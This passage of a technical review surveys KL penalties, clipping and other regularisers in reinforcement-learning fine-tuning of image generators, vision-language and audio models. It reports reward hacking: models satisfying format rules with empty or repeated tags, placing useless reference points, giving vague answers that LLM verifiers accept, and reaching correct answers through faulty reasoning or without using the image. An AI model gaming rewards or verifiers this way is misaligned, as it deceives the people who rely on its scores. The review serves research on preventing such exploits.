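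The falling scores correspond to visible faults in the images. When trained on the text-rendering reward, the uncorrected model filled more and more of the picture with lettering until it ignored everything else. On another prompt, its predictions at the noisiest steps already contained only the main subjects, a dog and a table. When trained on PickScore, it produced almost identical faces for different seeds and distorted body proportions, even though its gold score had risen by 16%.

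The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* adds a comparison with a KL penalty on text rendering, with a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster, and when both used the penalty, it consistently did better than Flow-GRPO. There is no such test for GenEval, but the published numbers allow a rough comparison. GRPO-Guard without the penalty and Liu and colleagues' penalised run both reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.87 in the first and rose from 0.87 to 1.03 in the second. The starting values differ because the two papers measured quality on different prompts, but on this task GRPO-Guard's correction to clipping does not look like a full substitute for the penalty.

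Better clipping also cannot correct the reward. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not close the gap between the proxy reward and the true goal, so a model can still exploit that gap through a series of moderate updates.

### Limiting each update by its divergence

GRPO-Guard recentres the ratio, but whether an update exceeds the limit still depends on the noise drawn during sampling. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Flow-DPPO*. If the KL divergence between the old and new policies at a step is D, the log-ratio has a mean of −D and a standard deviation of √(2D). At D = 0.5, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so two samples for the same pair of policies can easily fall on opposite sides of a clipping limit.

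The divergence D contains no such noise, and it can be calculated from the two means that training already computes. Flow-DPPO therefore discards an update when D exceeds a threshold and the update would push the policy further away. The advantage and the ratio determine the direction. If an output has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, it has already become more likely, and the update would make it more likely still. The reverse holds for a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. Flow-DPPO always allows updates in the other direction, so a policy that has moved too far can move back. When Ping and colleagues removed this exception, training collapsed.

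They trained three generators on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, and checked them with PickScore on a different set of prompts.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval2 (reward) | 12.4 | 56.6 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| | PickScore (held out) | 19.99 | 19.33 | 19.94 | 20.45 |
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | GenEval2 (reward) | 25.4 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
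| | PickScore (held out) | 20.05 | 20.84 | 18.45 | 21.27 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval2 (reward) | 23.3 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| | PickScore (held out) | 21.91 | 21.85 | 21.03 | 21.60 |

GRPO-Guard's advantage over Flow-GRPO did not hold for all of these models. On FLUX.2, its held-out PickScore fell well below the starting value and its HPSv2 fell from 0.230 to 0.167, while Flow-GRPO raised both scores. Flow-DPPO had the best held-out scores on two of the three models. On FLUX.1-dev, it reached the highest reward, but its PickScore fell slightly more than Flow-GRPO's.

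Like clipping, Flow-DPPO's threshold puts no fixed limit on total drift from the reference model, but the drift was smaller than with clipping in most settings. On FLUX.2, the final divergence from the reference model was 0.00017, compared with 0.00077 for Flow-GRPO and 0.00107 for GRPO-Guard. But with an alternative sampler that adds less noise, Flow-DPPO drifted further on FLUX.2 than the clipped version did.

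Ping and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty towards the reference model still helps once each update has a precise limit. They trained FLUX.2 on GenEval2 and several preference scores together, with three values of the penalty weight β. A value of 0.001 curbed early exploitation of PickScore and HPSv2, and the final GenEval2 score was higher than without the penalty. No other reward was worse at the end. The penalty and the update limit therefore seem complementary, although the test covered only one model and one combination of rewards.

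### Anchoring the model to data

The penalties described so far compare the policy with the reference model on noisy images that the policy has produced. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the penalty fails for this reason. As the policy is optimised for reward, its intermediate images become unlike those the reference model was trained on. The reference model's predictions for them are then unreliable, so a small difference between the two models does not show that the image is good.

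Researchers trained Cosmos2.5, a video generator from NVIDIA, with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, ten times the larger of the values in their other Flow-GRPO runs. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through training, but noise textures still appeared in videos from later checkpoints. The policy may also have settled too far from the reference model, since a stable divergence can still be large. A flat KL curve is therefore poor evidence that training is preserving video quality.

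DDRL instead takes its noisy images from a dataset. At each update it adds the standard diffusion training loss, which measures how well the model removes noise from real images or videos. Up to a constant, this loss is the forward KL divergence from the data to the policy. For a single denoising step, the two directions of KL are equal because the two normal distributions have equal variance. Over the whole process, the direction matters because it determines whether the comparison uses noisy images from the data or from the policy.

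Simply swapping reverse KL for forward KL would change the optimal policy. DDRL avoids this in theory by transforming the reward. Let q be the data distribution, and choose Z so that q(x) · exp((r(x) − Z)/β) sums to 1. The objective is

average over p of [ −exp(−(r − Z)/β) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

Increasing p(x) slightly changes the first term at a rate of −exp(−(r(x) − Z)/β) and the second at a rate of q(x)/p(x). The two cancel when

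p(x) = q(x) · exp((r(x) − Z)/β)

which is the familiar exponential solution, with the data in place of the reference model. The practical algorithm omits the transformation and uses ordinary group advantages, so this result does not strictly apply to it.

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL in eight settings, combining two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two rewards, and either text or an image as the input. People compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them. In all eight settings, DDRL won more votes than it lost against each of the untrained model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. In five of them, DanceGRPO lost the vote to DDRL despite having a higher reward.

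One of these cases shows over-optimisation against human judgement. For the smaller model with image input, DanceGRPO raised the VideoAlign reward from 0.079 to 0.254, while DDRL raised it only to 0.177. But DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by 6.4 percentage points, whereas the untrained model lost by 4.2. Flow-GRPO's reward ended slightly below where it began in this setting, and it lost by 13 points.

DDRL does not need to keep the reference model in memory and uses about half as many network evaluations as Flow-GRPO, but it does need suitable data. The extra loss is ordinary supervised training, so with a good dataset it could improve the videos even without preventing exploitation. Ye and colleagues report that DDRL also works with synthetic data, which makes it less likely that data quality explains all of the improvement.

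### Penalties on the finished images

The per-step penalty constrains the finished images only indirectly, so *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps it for stability and adds a second term that depends on the images themselves. One version of this term raises an image's reward for being close to images from the original model and far from the other images in its group. An image that closely resembles the others in its group loses reward, even if it scores perfectly on the task.

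The method builds on RAM, which trains on finished images without tracking the probability of every denoising step. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the version just described reached 0.95 on GenEval, with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time than RAM with a tuned velocity penalty. For text rendering, a version that directly rewards perceptual variety reached 0.96 with 17% more diversity. Training was at least 36 times faster than with Flow-GRPO, so the underlying algorithm may cause much of the slowness of penalised training.

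Faster methods can still benefit from a penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) added an adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT, another fast method, and found that the model produced fewer plain white backgrounds while keeping its high rewards.

### Methods that follow the reward's gradient

GRPO uses only the value of the reward. When the reward is a neural network, a developer can also compute how each pixel should change to raise the score and pass that gradient back into the generator. This speeds up optimisation but also makes the reward easier to exploit. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods, DRaFT and ReFL, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both reached high aesthetic scores, but the images lost variety and stopped matching their prompts.

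SQDF applies the reward gradient to one denoising step at a time. It denoises a noisy image by one step, uses a second model to predict the finished image, and scores the prediction. The gradient of that score updates the step, subject to a KL penalty. SQDF also gives less weight to early steps, where the prediction is least reliable, and reuses earlier samples to preserve variety.

Kang and colleagues tested whether adding a penalty to DDPO and DRaFT would make them perform as well as SQDF. They trained all three methods at a range of penalty strengths, which is fairer than comparing them at a single value of β that may suit one method. They then plotted the reward each run reached against its prompt alignment and diversity. SQDF had the best trade-off over most of the range, so tuning the penalty did not make up for the difference between the algorithms.

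A second experiment allowed only a limited number of queries to the true aesthetic score, and the gradient-based methods trained on a learned approximation of it. PPO reached an aesthetic score of 6.63, with ImageReward at −1.35. The better-scoring version of SEIKO, which passes the gradient back through the whole denoising process, reached 7.80, with ImageReward at −1.69. SQDF, also trained on a learned approximation, reached 7.87, with ImageReward at 1.14, and scored higher than SEIKO on both measures of diversity. All three methods had a KL penalty, but the images from PPO and SEIKO still lost their connection to the prompt.

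## Vision-language models trained with the penalty weakened or removed

In the image-generation experiments, the KL penalty helped mainly by preserving image quality. Developers of vision-language models that reason before answering disagree about whether to use the penalty at all, mostly because of concerns about stability. Some omit it because it limits how much the model can learn, while others report that training breaks down without it.

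### Recipes that drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied modification of GRPO for text-only reasoning models, drops the KL penalty. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the rationale that divergence from the initial model is acceptable when the aim is to teach reasoning. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, so that promising but unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and gives every token in a batch equal weight. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also removes the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

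Without the penalty, a prompt contributes nothing to the update when its sampled answers all earn the same score, so DAPO discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

More recent text-only results also favour a weak penalty. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and found that lower β gave higher and more stable accuracy. However, their reference model was often a sharpened version of the starting model, with extra probability on answers that were already likely. Training towards that reference alone was unstable, which may partly explain why accuracy was lower and less stable at high β. They also warn that setting β to zero can make the model put all its probability on one answer.

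*MM-Eureka* (2025) trained its 32-billion-parameter model first without a KL penalty, to encourage exploration, and then with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001, to stabilise training.

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University removed the KL penalty entirely when training two vision-language models, GLM-4.1V-Thinking and GLM-4.5V. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that KL divergence usually rises faster in vision-language models than in text-only ones during reinforcement learning, but that using a penalty to suppress the rise "noticeably constrained" the model's capabilities. The failure here was that the model learned less than it could have, rather than over-optimisation or training collapse. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown.

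### Training collapse without the penalty

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs a room contains or how far apart two objects are. The training set had more than 100,000 questions, with answers computed from 3D scans. The reward depended on the accuracy of the answer and, when the prompt asked for reasoning, on whether the response used the required tags.

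Liao and colleagues found that training easily collapsed when β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, was zero. Their evidence is a curve of the format reward, which broke down without the penalty but not with a β of 0.0001. Because the proxy reward fell, this was training collapse rather than over-optimisation. They suggest the need for a penalty may be specific to spatial reasoning.

Even with the tiny penalty, the models also improved substantially on VSI-Bench, a separate benchmark of spatial questions. The 2-billion-parameter model rose from 23.3 to 35.4 and the 7-billion-parameter model from 32.2 to 40.7. The larger model improved from 27.8 to 34.0 on route planning, which was not among the training topics.

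A similar collapse occurred in image segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object. In *SAM-R1*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about a request and then output a box and a reference point for the object. A separate segmentation model, SAM, turned these into a mask, and the reward depended on the mask's IoU with the true mask. An IoU above 0.8 earned 4 points, above 0.7 earned 3, above 0.5 earned 2, and anything lower earned 0.

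Without the KL penalty, the model learned well at first, but after about 100 steps its performance began to fluctuate sharply, and training then collapsed. Huang and colleagues restored the penalty but kept two of DAPO's other changes, the higher clipping limit and the equal weighting of tokens. These changes gave the model more freedom to explore and, with the penalty in place, raised average IoU on ReasonSeg, a benchmark of requests that require reasoning, from 57.8% with standard GRPO to 60.2%.

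Both studies compared training with and without a penalty but, unlike a later study of locating elements on a screen, did not report a range of β values. They show that training can collapse without a penalty, but not how strong the penalty generally needs to be.

### Other ways to keep training stable

The GLM models show that a penalty is not the only way to avoid collapse. Their developers describe several other choices that affected stability:

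- **Initial training:** Before reinforcement learning, the models learned from carefully filtered examples of long reasoning. Examples with large amounts of meaningless reasoning led to severe instability or collapse later.
- **Sampling:** Drawing tokens from the full vocabulary prevented the garbled text that appeared late in training when the least likely tokens were excluded.
- **Entropy bonus:** A term that rewards varied output eventually caused garbled text and collapse, so the developers removed it.
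- **Averaging:** Averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers was more stable than weighting all tokens equally.

The first of these may explain much of the disagreement. Liao and colleagues began reinforcement learning without first training the model on examples of reasoning, and SAM-R1 also learned to reason from scratch. A model that already reasons coherently and follows the required format may need the penalty less. But the projects also differ in model size, task and training algorithm, and none tested this explanation directly.

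The GLM developers also had to deal with uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong and so contribute nothing to the update. In a pilot run, the model answered more than half of all prompts with over 90% accuracy after 200 steps. They therefore sampled extra prompts, using the recent share of uniform groups to decide how many. If 60% of groups were uniform, for example, they would sample 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as many prompts. From this larger set, they kept the prompts with the most even mix of right and wrong answers.

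### Empty tags, extra tags and useless points

A model can learn the wrong behaviour even when training is stable. In one setup, Liao and colleagues asked the model to describe what it saw in the video before answering, and gave it a format reward for using the right tags. Some responses satisfied the format rule with an empty pair of tags followed by a short answer, without describing the video.

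The researchers then added a reward for length. In some of the new responses, the model earned it by adding more pairs of reasoning and answer tags, again without any meaningful reasoning. The first rule checked for tags and the second for length, but neither checked whether the text was useful.

The model may also have gained little from writing real observations. Before training, Qwen2-VL scored lower when prompted to think or observe first than when prompted only for the answer. The best 2-billion-parameter model in the study was trained without reasoning tags or a format reward, so it had no format rule to exploit. It scored 35.4, compared with 31.2 for the model trained to observe first.

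SAM-R1 had a similar problem with its reference points, which are positive if they mark something inside the object and negative if they mark something to exclude. The model produced almost only positive points, so Huang and colleagues increased the reward by one when a response contained both kinds. The model then added negative points, but usually at the edge of the image, where they did not help separate the object from its surroundings. When the researchers required both kinds to lie inside the box, the model placed even the negative points directly on the object. Performance fell, and the researchers abandoned the bonus.

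The second version of the SAM-R1 bonus fits the definition of over-optimisation, since the model satisfied the rule while its segmentation got worse. The empty tags are harder to classify because the model exploited a rule but its scores on VSI-Bench still rose, and nobody measured the quality of the reasoning separately.

### Why a tiny β does not stop these exploits

Liao and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 by default, so the penalty that prevented collapse was probably active when the exploits appeared. The odds formula for the optimal policy implies that the penalty would have had little effect on the exploits, because at this β a reward gap of just 0.001 multiplies an exploit's odds by about 22,000.

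Suppose that only one response in a million from the reference model uses an exploit. The exploit becomes as common as the normal answer once its reward advantage reaches

β × log(1,000,000) = 0.0001 × 13.8 ≈ 0.0014

A bonus for extra length could easily exceed that. The penalty could in principle still suppress a much rarer exploit, but the model would be unlikely to produce one during training, and so unlikely to learn it. GRPO's true optimum differs somewhat from the one this formula gives, but not in a way that would make such a small β effective.

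The size of the updates supports the same conclusion. With the K3 estimator, which Liao and colleagues used, the penalty pushes down the log-probability of a sampled token with a force of β(1 − u), where u is again the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the token has become more likely during training, u is between 0 and 1, so the force is less than β. The reward pushes the other way with a force equal to the advantage, which is typically around 1. For an exploit with an advantage of 1, the penalty's force is therefore less than one ten-thousandth of the reward's.

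The same penalty can still matter when all the responses in a group score the same, because it is then the only source of gradient. In the visual-spatial experiments, the format reward reached its maximum early, so many responses no longer differed on that part of the reward. A tiny penalty might prevent aimless drift in such cases without stopping drift that earns reward. This would explain how a coefficient of 0.0001 could prevent collapse but not exploits, although Liao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

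### One faulty reward in a mixture of tasks

The GLM models trained on many types of task at once, including science questions, documents, charts, videos and computer interfaces. Each type of task had its own verifier, a program or language model that compares the response with a reference answer. In an early experiment, the verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the verifiers for two groups of general image questions were not.

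On single-image questions, the model adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On multi-image questions, it learned shortcuts that repeatedly exploited flaws in the verifier. The science reward stopped growing after step 150. Scores on science benchmarks fell sharply, even though the science verifier was sound, and the overall multimodal score also fell.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes this as a collapse across all domains. In this report's terms, it was over-optimisation, because the flawed rewards kept rising while held-out scores fell. The harm also spread to tasks with accurate rewards. A curve of the total reward could have hidden the problem, since the inflated scores on image questions would offset the stalled science reward.

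Harmful changes could plausibly spread from one task to another because all the tasks train the same model. Useful changes did spread in a separate experiment, where training on science questions alone also made the model better at locating objects and operating computer interfaces.

Other pilot runs produced simpler exploits after more than 500 training iterations. When asked to count objects, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10", and when asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models used as verifiers accepted these answers, perhaps because neither contradicts the reference answer.

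The developers responded by improving the verifiers. They required the model to mark its final answer with special tokens, so that the verifier compared only that part with the reference. They made multiple-choice questions open-ended to remove the reward for lucky guesses. They also wrote separate rules for each domain, since "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but not to a request to copy text from an image. They recommend testing each verifier on typical model outputs before training.

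The paper does not report whether a KL penalty was active in the faulty-reward experiment, or compare results with and without one. The experiment is strong evidence that a single bad reward can damage a model trained on many good ones, but it provides little evidence about the penalty's effect.

### Thought collapse in agents

Problems with reasoning can also appear when the reward is accurate but does not depend on the reasoning. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language agents, which take a series of actions in response to what they see. In their main task, the agent sees four playing cards and builds a formula equal to 24, adding one number or symbol at a time. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses a point for a wrong formula or an illegal move. The agent writes out its reasoning before each move, but only the moves affect the reward.

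During training with PPO, the reasoning became repetitive and unrelated to the cards, which Wei and colleagues call thought collapse. In one game, the agent got stuck at the partial formula "(10-" and repeatedly chose numbers the rules did not allow. It also listed different cards at almost every step, although the cards had not changed. Thought collapse also occurred in a 13-billion-parameter model, and doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not help.

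The 7-billion-parameter agent solved 3.0% of games before reinforcement learning and 2.5% after. The agent never became good at earning the reward, so this was not over-optimisation. The failure resembles diversity collapse, except that the agent repeated itself across different situations, not just for the same prompt. In a second environment, where the agent carried out household tasks, both the reward and the success rate fell during training, so this was also a training collapse.

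GTR, the proposed remedy, uses GPT-4o to check the agent's reasoning at every step and rewrite it when it is wrong. The agent learns to imitate the corrected reasoning while PPO continues to train its actions. Its success rate in the card game rose to 17.5%. Imitation without reinforcement learning reached 11.0%, and GPT-4o reached 13.5% with the same calculation tool it used for the corrections. The agent therefore learned something from the game that it could not have learned from GPT-4o alone.

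Simply scoring the reasoning worked less well. When a vision-language model judged each thought and its score was added to the reward, the average return rose somewhat but the success rate did not. Gradually reducing the weight of the imitation term also failed, and the reasoning began to lose consistency again.

Wei and colleagues list a small entropy bonus in their training settings but no KL penalty. A penalty might have kept the reasoning closer to the original, but the original agent won only 3% of games, so staying close to it would not have been enough. The corrections gave the agent a better example to follow, which a frozen reference model cannot do.

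### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning without visible collapse. The GLM developers acknowledge that their models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps, and that training may strengthen those steps because the reward depends only on the outcome. Some models reach correct answers while ignoring the image.

Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, tried to measure how often reward hacking happens. They sampled 500 responses from each of four benchmarks, covering visual mathematics, charts, science questions and general perception. Ten experts independently reviewed each response, with a GPT-based judge as an additional reference. A response counted as reward hacking if a strict majority agreed that its answer was correct but its reasoning contained clear errors,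 contradictions or shortcuts.

One of their examples asks for the area of a parallelogram with sides of 6 and 9 and an angle of 30 degrees. The model MiniCPM used the formula for the area of a triangle, ½ × 9 × 6 × sin 30°, and gave the result as 27. The expression equals 13.5, but 27 is the correct area of the parallelogram, so an answer-only reward would give this response full marks.

Deng and colleagues developed a training method that also rewards important intermediate steps. To find these steps, they give the model progressively more of a worked solution and measure how much each addition changes its chance of answering correctly. During training, a step earns credit if it contains a key piece of text from the solution. Compared with two earlier reasoning models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, their model had a lower rate of reward hacking on every benchmark:

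| Benchmark | Average reduction in hacking rate |
|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 4.7% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 3.3% |
| ScienceQA (science) | 2.5% |
| MME (general perception) | 3.0% |

The paper reports only these reductions, not the hacking rates themselves, so readers cannot tell whether hacking was rare or common to begin with. The reductions are also small for samples of this size. If they are in percentage points, a 3% reduction is 15 responses out of 500. If hacking rates were near 10%, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points between two independent samples.

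The label also covers more than over-optimisation. A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning before any reinforcement learning, and Deng and colleagues list MiniCPM as a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for reasoning. To show that optimisation caused the problem, researchers would need to apply the same labels at several points in training and find that the rate rose. A KL penalty would do little to prevent faulty reasoning that the reference model already produces often.

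## Models that answer without using the image or the sound

A vision-language model can sometimes earn a reward for a correct final answer without using the image. A geometry problem may state in words every length marked on the diagram, and a multiple-choice question may have only one plausible option. Training then strengthens whatever produced the right answer, even if the model ignored the image. The same can happen with questions about audio recordings.

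### Improving without looking

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested how much of the benefit of training comes from the images. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with every image replaced by a blank gray one, then tested it with real images. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 30.0%, compared with 41.3% after training on real images. Training on blank images gave about half of the gain in this model and 78% of it in a 7-billion-parameter model. Almost all of the gain disappeared without images at test time, so the trained models did use the images, but much of their improvement had not come from learning to read them.

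Longer training on real images made the model worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate. The task used pairs of images with different answers, and the share of pairs the model solved fell from 45.5% to about 41% in two runs of 400 steps. Accuracy on the geometry test rose to about 44% and 45% in the same runs. Both runs used a KL penalty with a β of 0.01, although restarts may have weakened it by moving the reference model forward. The decline is not inevitable, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps with its vision encoder frozen improved slightly on the same task.

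In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models trained with GRPO and DAPO and tested them without the images. The GRPO model's scores barely dropped, and the DAPO model's scores improved, by 3.5% on the MathVista benchmark. This may be partly because some benchmark questions can be answered without the images. Ye and colleagues found that, even before reinforcement learning, a model tested without images kept about two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, but only about a quarter on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

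Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, measured at different points in training how often an 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to questions about the order of events after the video's frames were shuffled. The rate was already about 77% early in training and jumped to 91% between roughly steps 16 and 24. The curve was almost the same for two random seeds.

Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. Adding the penalty before the jump brought the rate down to 60% after 50 steps of training, while adding it after the jump left the rate at 78% or higher. But the penalty and the measurement used the same kind of shuffling, so the lower rate is weak evidence that the model made better use of the video. At the weaker of the two strengths tested, a correct answer that stayed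 the same after shuffling earned 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. That may help explain why accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

The ordinary KL penalty offers little protection here, because the reference model may already often guess from the wording of the question.

### A KL term that training maximises

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) adds to the training objective a second KL term intended to make the model's answers depend on the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues developed it in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) after examining 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% of the errors to misreading the image, such as attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

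For each response, PAPO calculates its probability twice with the same model, once given the full image and once given a copy with parts blacked out. The objective is

GRPO reward term − β · KL(policy ‖ reference) + γ · KL(policy with full image ‖ policy with masked image) − η · (entropy with full image + entropy with masked image)

The two KL terms have opposite signs. Training minimises the first, which compares two models given the same image, to keep the policy close to the reference model. It maximises the second, which compares one model's predictions with and without parts of the image, to make the predictions depend on those parts. Minimising a KL divergence has a natural stopping point at zero, but the divergence has no upper limit, so the second term can keep growing after further increases have stopped being useful.

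To make the copy, the method divides the image into 14-by-14-pixel squares and blacks out each with probability 0.6. Random masking worked better than covering the most salient regions. Blacking out the whole image worked worse than covering 60%, perhaps because it rewards the model for responding to any image, whatever it shows.

Wang and colleagues tested PAPO on eight benchmarks. The second pair of scores in the table covers the tasks that depend most on the image.

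| Model size (parameters) | Base algorithm | Overall accuracy, without → with PAPO | Vision-dependent tasks, without → with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | GRPO | 46.8 → 49.3 | 44.0 → 46.7 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 47.9 → 49.9 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 58.8 → 61.7 | 54.1 → 59.4 |
| 3 billion | DAPO | 52.4 → 55.2 | 49.1 → 52.9 |
| 7 billion | DAPO | 55.0 → 63.2 | 51.8 → 59.8 |

PAPO also reduced perception errors by 30.5%, but the largest gain in the table is misleading because the 7-billion-parameter DAPO run without PAPO collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues stabilised that run with an entropy term alone, it scored 62.3, only 0.9 points below PAPO. In the 7-billion-parameter GRPO comparison, one counting benchmark accounts for about three-fifths of the average gain.

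In these experiments, removing the ordinary KL penalty from GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 58.8 to 61.3, even without PAPO. Adding PAPO then raised it only to 61.5. The perception term made a clearer difference for the 3-billion-parameter model, where adding PAPO to GRPO without the penalty raised the average from 50.2 to 53.2.

### How the perception term was over-optimised

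The model can increase the perception term without getting better at using the image. Suppose it gives a correct answer a probability of 0.5 with the full image and 0.25 with the masked one. If training lowers the second probability to 0.05 and leaves the first unchanged, the log-ratio between them rises from 0.7 to 2.3, but the model is no more likely to give the correct answer with the full image.

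The formula used in training can be exploited in another way, because it also rewards responses that the full image makes less likely. Wang and colleagues compute the term as r − 1 − log r, where r is the response's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. (This r is the inverse of the ratio in DeepSeekMath's estimator, so the formula's average, as printed, is not exactly the KL divergence.) The term is 0 when r is 1, but it rises to 0.31 when r is 2 and to 0.19 when r is 0.5.

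The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed with a weight (γ) of 0.02 and no entropy terms. The same weight gave the best results for the 3-billion-parameter model, but at 0.04 that model also collapsed, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4, compared with 47.9 with GRPO alone. Adding the entropy terms did not prevent this. Masking the whole image made collapse happen faster.

Responses from the collapsed 7-billion-parameter model often began with relevant reasoning and then drifted into unrelated text, stray numbers and apparent nonsense. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, rated them about 18% less relevant to the question than responses from a GRPO model. The perception term also varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the term by producing unpredictable text. The accuracy reward fell too, so this was a training collapse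 caused by over-optimising an added term.

Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is, rose for both the full and the masked image as training broke down. This led Wang and colleagues to penalise both entropies, which they call the double entropy loss. They compared it with three other ways of stabilising the 7-billion-parameter model at a γ of 0.02:

| Change | Collapse | Overall accuracy |
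|---|---|---|
| Stronger ordinary KL penalty | prevented | 60.4 |
| Entropy penalty, full image only | prevented | 61.1 |
| Entropy penalty, masked image only | delayed | – |
| Double entropy loss | prevented | 61.7 |

The double entropy loss prevented collapse with a coefficient (η) of 0.03 or 0.05, but at 0.01 the model still collapsed late in training. The collapsed run averaged 59.4, above GRPO's 58.8, because it scored 92.5 on the counting benchmark, so an average over benchmarks can fail to show a collapse.

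The ordinary KL penalty helps here because nonsense is unlikely under the reference model. Without that penalty, training collapsed at a γ of 0.02 even with the double entropy loss, and Wang and colleagues recommend 0.01. However, the penalty applies only to responses given the full image, so it does not directly limit how the model's predictions change when the image is masked.

*Thinking with Deltas* combines both uses of KL. It maximises the divergence between predictions for the original and a masked image, and minimises the divergence between predictions for the original and a slightly noisy one, which should make the model react to missing content but not to harmless noise. The method does not penalise divergence from a reference model, but it does penalise entropy on the altered images. Across general and medical benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the GRPO version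 of the method averaged 69.7%, compared with 67.2% for PAPO and 65.4% for GRPO alone.

### Losing track of the recording

Audio models can also improve without learning much from sound. *Omni-R1* (Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) found that much of GRPO's gain on audio questions came from better reasoning about text. Fine-tuning on text alone also improved the model's scores on audio questions.

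In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's use of a recording changes during a response. The model typically starts by describing the recording, then reasons from that description and pays less attention to the recording itself. They call this decline "late-stage modality collapse", where "late" means late in the response, not late in training.

Xiao and colleagues measure the share of the model's attention that goes to the audio as it generates each token. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, and each head divides its attention among earlier positions in the input and response. They add up the attention each head gives to audio positions, take the highest total in each of the last five layers, and average the five values.

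The share of attention that goes to audio tends to fall as a response grows, because there is more text to attend to. To correct for this, the researchers compared attention per audio position with attention per text position, before and after the model moved from describing to reasoning. In Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, the model they started from, relative attention to audio fell by about 27% at this transition. The drop was therefore present before their own reinforcement learning began, and the comparison does not show that GRPO made it worse.

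The recording was still useful at that stage. When the starting model continued from the first quarter of one of its own responses, its accuracy was 17 points higher with the recording than without it. When it continued from the first half, the difference was still 6 points.

Their method, Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO), changes GRPO in two ways. GRPO gives every token in a response equal weight, although many tokens follow from the text alone. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens depend strongly on the image, and concentrates its updates on them. MAPO makes a similar change for audio. For each token it calculates

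Δh = entropy without the audio − entropy with the audio

and gives more weight to tokens for which Δh is far from zero in either direction.

MAPO also adds a loss of −log(attention to audio) on content words such as nouns and verbs. The loss is stronger towards the end of the response and weaker when the answer is correct. When only a small set of parameters was trained, GRPO averaged 69.5% on four audio benchmarks. The new token weights raised this to 70.5%, and adding the attention loss raised it to 71.4%. When all parameters were trained, MAPO reached 73.3% and GRPO 71.0%.

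Higher attention is weak evidence by itself, since MAPO trains for it directly. Xiao and colleagues therefore also replaced recordings with silence. On 200 questions that the original model had answered incorrectly without audio, MAPO's accuracy fell from 67% to 17%, and GRPO's from 60% to 21%. MAPO was more accurate than GRPO with the recordings and depended on them more.

The training objective included an ordinary KL penalty, with a recommended β of 0.002. The paper does not compare this with a stronger penalty or with no penalty, so the penalty may have limited some drift. But it could not be expected to stop the decay, because the reference model was the starting model, in which attention to the recording already faded.

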